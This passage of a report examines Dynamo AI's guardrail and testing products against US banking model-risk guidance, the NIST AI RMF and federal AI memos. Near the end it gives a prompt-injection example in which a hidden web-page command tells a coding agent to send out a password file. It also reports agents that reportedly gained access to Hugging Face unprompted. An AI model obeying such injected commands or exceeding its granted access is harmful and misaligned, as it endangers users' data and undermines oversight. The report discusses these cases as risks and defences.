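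Her testimony dealt mostly with people whom AI might treat unfairly. Almost 50 million US adults have too little credit history for common scoring models, and lenders may use details such as a person's email provider or type of device to predict how they will handle money. She wanted agencies to enforce existing law and firms to disclose their use of AI. One of her examples was a $2.5 million settlement in Massachusetts with a student lender that had not taken reasonable steps against unfair lending by its AI underwriting models. A chatbot guardrail would not have prevented the harm, because it arose in the model that scored the applicants.

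### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is shorter and less demanding than SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not call for annual model reviews, and banks decide how closely to examine a model based on its importance. Reviewers still need "sufficient independence", but the agencies consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation.

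They also accepted part of Lau's point about explainability. They wrote that for some models, it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others than to evaluate its theory. But this doesn't apply to chatbots, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would let vendors as well as banks comment formally, much as Lau had recommended. Nearly three months later, on 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

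The exclusion weakens the compliance argument for Dynamo AI's products. A salesperson can no longer tell a US bank that its chatbot needs testing because examiners will apply SR 11-7 to it. Most commentators took the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

That opinion piece instead favours the reading that governance still applies but the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* similarly concludes that bankers must deal with many AI concerns themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, but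 the risk of lawsuits gives banks a reason to control their chatbots beyond satisfying examiners.

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were already applying the stricter approach. They validated generative AI by default, including assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. In March 2026, Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model-risk leader at Citi, proposed that banks formally classify such systems as models. But Bank of America and Goldman Sachs adopted their practice while SR 11-7 was in force, so it doesn't show what they will do without that guidance.

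The second reading fits the text better, because the footnote tells banks to find appropriate controls. But that reading gives Dynamo AI a weaker selling point, because each bank can decide which controls are appropriate and may settle for human review or a narrower chatbot.

Dynamo AI's marketing no longer depends on SR 11-7. By November 2026, its financial services page named neither that letter nor SR 26-2. Instead, the company offered evidence for "model selection, validation, approval, and ongoing oversight" and said it mapped its records to control frameworks that auditors and regulators already use. It also promised that "pre-approved policy replaces case-by-case legal review". That would save time on routine uses, but a bank would still need someone to notice when a new use did not fit the approved policy.

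### The guardrail as a model

SR 26-2 probably covers the guardrail that checks a chatbot, although it excludes the chatbot itself. The Federal Reserve text applies to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models" and defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates. A DynamoGuard filter takes in text and returns a score. A list of banned words would fall outside the definition, because the agencies exclude rule-based software that is not based on statistical theory. A bank could argue that a filter built from a small language model counts as generative AI, but the filter is used to classify text.

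A guardrail that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements may also deserve closer attention, even if it is small, because the agencies generally consider models with that purpose riskier. For vendor products, they describe sound practice as understanding the design, development data and performance, then monitoring the results. The bank should also document and evaluate any changes it makes to suit its business. Those changes are extensive with DynamoGuard, because the bank writes the rule and corrects the training labels.

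DynamoEval's reports can help with this work. Under SR 11-7, however, a bank could not rely only on a model's developer to judge the model's quality, and the same concern applies when a company tests its own guardrail. Standard tests may not be enough either. According to a commentary on SR 26-2 in the newsletter Open Banker, validators must now work out when a model can be expected to perform satisfactorily.

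They should check how many of the guardrail's alerts are real violations. According to Dynamo AI's summary of the testimony, the service checks over 1 million user interactions a day in total. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1 million interactions break a rule, the guardrail detects 95% of violations, and it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable interactions.

| | Real violations | Acceptable interactions | Total |
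|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are real. Spending one minute on each alert would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the guardrail blocked everything it flagged, the bank would need fewer reviewers, but 9,999 acceptable interactions would be interrupted.

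The share of alerts that are real depends on how rare violations are, so a bank with a tenth of the traffic and a tenth of the violations would get the same 0.94%. If one interaction in 100 broke the rule, about 49% of the same guardrail's alerts would be real. A figure measured on a benchmark that is half violations is therefore a poor guide to the alerts that reviewers will see.

For half the alerts to be real at the original rate of 100 violations per million, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 acceptable interactions. The Playbook's minimum benchmark of 100 examples is far too small to show that. If 50 of the examples are acceptable and the guardrail flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 0.01%, a bank would need to test about 30,000 acceptable texts with no false alarms.

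Dynamo AI promises on its financial-services page to "reduce false positives" through tuning, but gives no false-positive rate from before or after tuning. A bank could measure the rate on its own traffic by running the guardrail for a few weeks without blocking anything and having staff label the alerts. Staff would also need to label a sample of the messages the guardrail did not flag, but violations are so rare that a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of the ones it missed.

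## The NIST framework, the consortium and US government work

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) also recommends testing a system in conditions similar to those in which it will be used. Dynamo AI cites the framework when selling to US government bodies.

### The four functions

NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, after workshops and several rounds of public comment. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's central chapter, divides AI risk management into four functions, and each function into outcomes that an organisation can choose to pursue. NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

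Govern concerns the organisation itself. A bank with a customer chatbot makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, trains staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, the bank records what the chatbot is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what harm its mistakes could cause, then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing before launch and monitoring afterwards.

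According to the copy of the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* in AGORA, a policy archive, the Manage function is where an organisation uses the results to rank its risks and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each serious one. The organisation also makes someone responsible for switching off a system that doesn't work as intended.

| Function | What testing, filtering and logging can supply | What people have to do |
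|---|---|---|
| Govern | Records showing that staff applied a policy | Set the tolerance for risk, assign responsibility, understand the law |
| Map | Evidence of a model's limits; a list of the tools an agent can reach | Define the purpose, consult those affected, decide whether to build |
| Measure | Red-teaming results, error rates, monitoring data | Choose what to measure, review the tests independently, hear complaints |
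| Manage | Blocked messages, alerts, a history of incidents | Rank the risks, accept what remains, shut the system down |

Dynamo AI's products best fit the framework's Measure function. Measure's 22 outcomes include monitoring a system in production and evaluating its security and privacy, which DynamoEval and DynamoGuard can help with. They also include assessing the environmental impact of training a model and giving users a way to appeal a result, which the products can't do. Like SR 11-7, the framework calls for people other than the system's front-line developers to take part in regular assessments.

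The 19 outcomes under Govern depend mostly on people. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then move to Map, because those functions establish what to test for. A bank that installs a guardrail first has skipped deciding what the guardrail should enforce. Dynamo AI similarly warns in the Playbook that firms without a risk assessment will struggle to demonstrate compliance.

Good results on one kind of test can also mislead. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including security, privacy and fairness, and considers a system only as trustworthy as the weakest of them. A chatbot that never leaks data but serves some groups of customers badly would still fall short.

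### The revision

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. These removals could affect the framework's outcomes on workforce diversity and perhaps the one on environmental impact, but not those on testing and monitoring. NIST may, however, change more than the White House asked. After revising the framework, NIST will update its playbook of suggested actions, which is unrelated to Dynamo AI's playbook.

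NIST added a generative AI profile to the framework in July 2024, with suggested actions for handling the technology's risks. The project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces a concept note dated 7 April 2026 for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. This favours products like DynamoGuard over a single test before launch, but it favours competing products equally. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. Its areas for future work include monitoring, collecting evidence, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for in an incident. A log can help with monitoring and evidence,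 but the parties still have to agree on their responsibilities.

"SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The framework has kept its name so far, even on NIST's renamed AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

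### The "NIST-RMF Ready" label

On its public-sector page, Dynamo AI offers to "map controls to the NIST AI RMF, OWASP, and MITRE ATLAS frameworks". OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The page also displays the label "NIST-RMF Ready" without explaining it.

The label may refer to NIST's older Risk Management Framework, which covers information systems in general, rather than to the AI framework. Federal agencies use the older framework to choose security controls for a system, check that they work and decide whether to authorise the system. The AI RMF cites it as separate guidance on security. On Dynamo AI's page, the label appears beside "CMMC Compliant" and "IL2-IL6 Ready", which refer to US defence requirements for cybersecurity and cloud services. This suggests that the label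 means the older framework.

On that reading, the label means that the company expects its software to fit into the authorisation process. It doesn't show that any agency has authorised the software, and an agency would still have to assess it as installed. If the label refers to the AI RMF instead, it means even less, because that framework is voluntary and has no checklist that a product could pass.

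Dynamo AI doesn't appear to have published a control-by-control mapping, which would be more informative. The Playbook's scope excludes any "holistic AI risk management framework" of the kind NIST has produced. The company says other playbooks in the series cover testing and evaluation, and invites readers to ask for details.

Other organisations have published such documents. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) states, line by line, whether each NIST outcome in the AI RMF falls wholly within one of the framework's controls or only overlaps with it. Aguardic, another software vendor, publishes a table that counts 14 categories as covered and three as partly covered. The table includes the work left to the customer's risk team, and Aguardic concedes that no single tool covers every category. But it marks the Govern category on policies and processes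 as "covered", and that category includes understanding the law, which software can't do for a bank. A buyer therefore needs to check what a vendor means by coverage.

A useful entry for Dynamo AI might match the security outcome to a specific DynamoEval test and list the test's error rate and the attacks it doesn't cover. The entry for executive responsibility should record that the product contributes nothing.

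### Membership of the consortium

A company can also associate itself with NIST by joining its AI consortium. NIST launched it in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), with more than 200 members. Members were to help develop guidelines in areas including red-teaming, risk management and watermarking synthetic content.

It is unconfirmed whether Dynamo AI has ever been a member of the consortium. Neither Dynamo AI nor DynamoFL appears on NIST's first member list, from February 2024, or on the list updated on 20 October 2026, and no company statement or list from the period between them has been found. The company could have joined after the first list and left before the second, since membership changed considerably. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Hugging Face appear only on the first list. LatticeFlow AI (2024), which also sells tools for testing AI, announced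 that it had joined two months after the launch, and it appears only on the second.

Membership in the consortium isn't an endorsement and would prove little about a product, because the joining process doesn't test what organisations sell. According to *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), organisations apply by sending NIST a letter describing their technical capabilities. NIST selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and members then sign a cooperative research agreement.

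According to the notice, NIST also renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and broadened its aims to measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI, including the promotion of US technology. NIST dropped "Safety" from the name, although one of the six task groups works on chemical and biological security. Others work on evaluation methods, documentation and a first draft of a standard for testing AI. If Dynamo AI wants to influence standards, as the Playbook recommends, these groups would be an obvious place to do it.

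### Memo M-25-21

Dynamo AI's most detailed public case to federal agencies is a blog post, *Dynamo Facilitates WH OMB Memo M-25-21* (Ross, 2025). It matches the company's products to an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office on federal use of AI. Unlike the NIST framework, the memo places duties on agencies.

Ross cited three sections. Section 2 requires agencies to write AI strategies that include testing and continuous monitoring, and to prepare their staff for AI. Section 4 requires minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI by a deadline Ross gave as 15 April 2026. A system is high-impact if it is the main basis for a consequential decision or action affecting someone's rights, liberties, safety or access to critical services. Section 7 lists seven factors that can create or worsen AI risks.

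Dynamo AI's products fit Section 2 reasonably well, because DynamoEval tests AI systems and DynamoGuard monitors them. Section 4 is harder to satisfy with these products because its duties depend on the decision an AI system supports. If an agency used one model to decide who receives a disability benefit and a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, a guardrail could check everything the chatbot writes, but the high-impact system would be the model that decides on the benefit.

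Ross made his strongest claim about Section 7, saying that the company's capabilities "directly mitigate each of these risks". Even a perfect match between product features and the memo would show only that the features are relevant. To show that they work, an agency would have to publish its error rates before and after installing them, or an assessor would have to find that they had helped the agency meet its duties. Ross instead cited deployments with Fortune 500 companies, which the memo doesn't govern. He also directed agencies to two sales channels, the Defense Department's Tradewinds marketplace and the reseller Carahsoft.

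### From compliance to security

Dynamo AI warned customers about European fines in January 2025, but by the end of that year it increasingly presented itself as a security company. Dynamo AI (2025) announced in December that the US Army had awarded it a contract to build tailored evaluations and guardrails, with automated tests for data leaks, jailbreaks and hallucinations. The Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies pay small firms to develop technology, funded the contract.

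The contract has the same title as a topic in the Army's xTechScalable AI 2 solicitation. According to Sweetspot, a site that collects government tenders, the Army wanted automated tools to assess and reduce risk "against an AI Risk Management Framework". The Army's request therefore included compliance with a framework, although the company's announcement emphasised reliability and security.

Dynamo AI's contract skipped the programme's first phase. Sweetspot's *xTechScalable AI 2* puts the ceiling for such awards at $2 million over 18 months, but the company hasn't said how much it received. The second phase produces prototypes for soldiers to evaluate, whereas Dynamo AI promised a "ready-to-deploy" toolkit by the end of the project. The award suggests that the Army found the proposal worth funding, but those evaluations will have to show whether the tools work. The Army's own news about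 AI suppliers carries a disclaimer that references to commercial products are not endorsements, as in Hepburn (2025), *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*, which covers a different contest.

On 16 April 2026, Christian Lau joined representatives of Meta, Cloudflare and Vannevar at a House Homeland Security Committee roundtable on cyberattacks, including the danger that Anthropic's Mythos model posed to critical infrastructure. His testimony the previous September had covered model-risk guidance and sandboxes. At the roundtable, by Dynamo AI's account, he argued that "AI security cannot stop at model safety" and called for runtime controls, which act while a system is running. This even stronger emphasis on security was not a response to the looser guidance that replaced SR 11-7, because the agencies made that change the next day.

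Runtime controls matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can act on a bad instruction before anyone reads its output. For example, a coding agent might open a web page containing a hidden command to send a password file to a stranger. Dynamo AI offers to check each action before the agent carries it out, then allow it, block it or ask a person to approve it. That check can fail if the filter doesn't recognise the attack. The company also offers to find and remove permissions an agent doesn't need, which is a stronger defence in this example because an agent that can't send files can't send the password file, however well the attacker disguises the command.

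### The case for slowing development

At the roundtable Lau also argued against slowing innovation, and Dynamo AI, in its account, called AI's development "inevitable". However, Chen (2026) reported in *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an "intentional global slowdown", with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The call followed incidents with autonomous agents, including one in which OpenAI systems reportedly gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without explicit instructions.

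Such incidents show that runtime controls protect only the systems on which someone has installed them. A bank's guardrail has no effect on an agent inside an AI laboratory, where a new model may act in unexpected ways before any customer has it. Testers look for the failures they can imagine, and a more capable model may fail in other ways. If new models also arrive faster than people can test them, the controls will always be designed for an earlier generation. A slowdown would give testers time to catch up.

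The concern is greatest when AI systems build better ones. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He objects to self-improvement without constraints, which is narrower than calling for a general slowdown. Those constraints would have to apply inside the companies that develop the models, so a customer can't impose them with a guardrail.

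Lau has a good practical reply. Attackers can already use capable models, and a slowdown would not take those models away. A bank or an army can control its own agents but not the pace of the leading laboratories. A global slowdown would also need rivals to cooperate, though they may see an advantage in continuing.

These points make a strong case for runtime controls, but they don't show that slowing down would be a mistake, since governments and companies could do both. The claim of inevitability is also weaker when the heads of three leading laboratories are asking for a slower pace. Both sides have commercial interests, since Dynamo AI gains customers as more organisations deploy AI, and a slowdown could protect the leading laboratories from challengers.

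The NIST framework allows for a decision not to proceed with an AI system, at least within a single organisation. Its Map function leads to an initial decision about whether to "design, develop, or deploy" the system at all, and under the Manage function the organisation reconsiders whether development should proceed once it has the test results.
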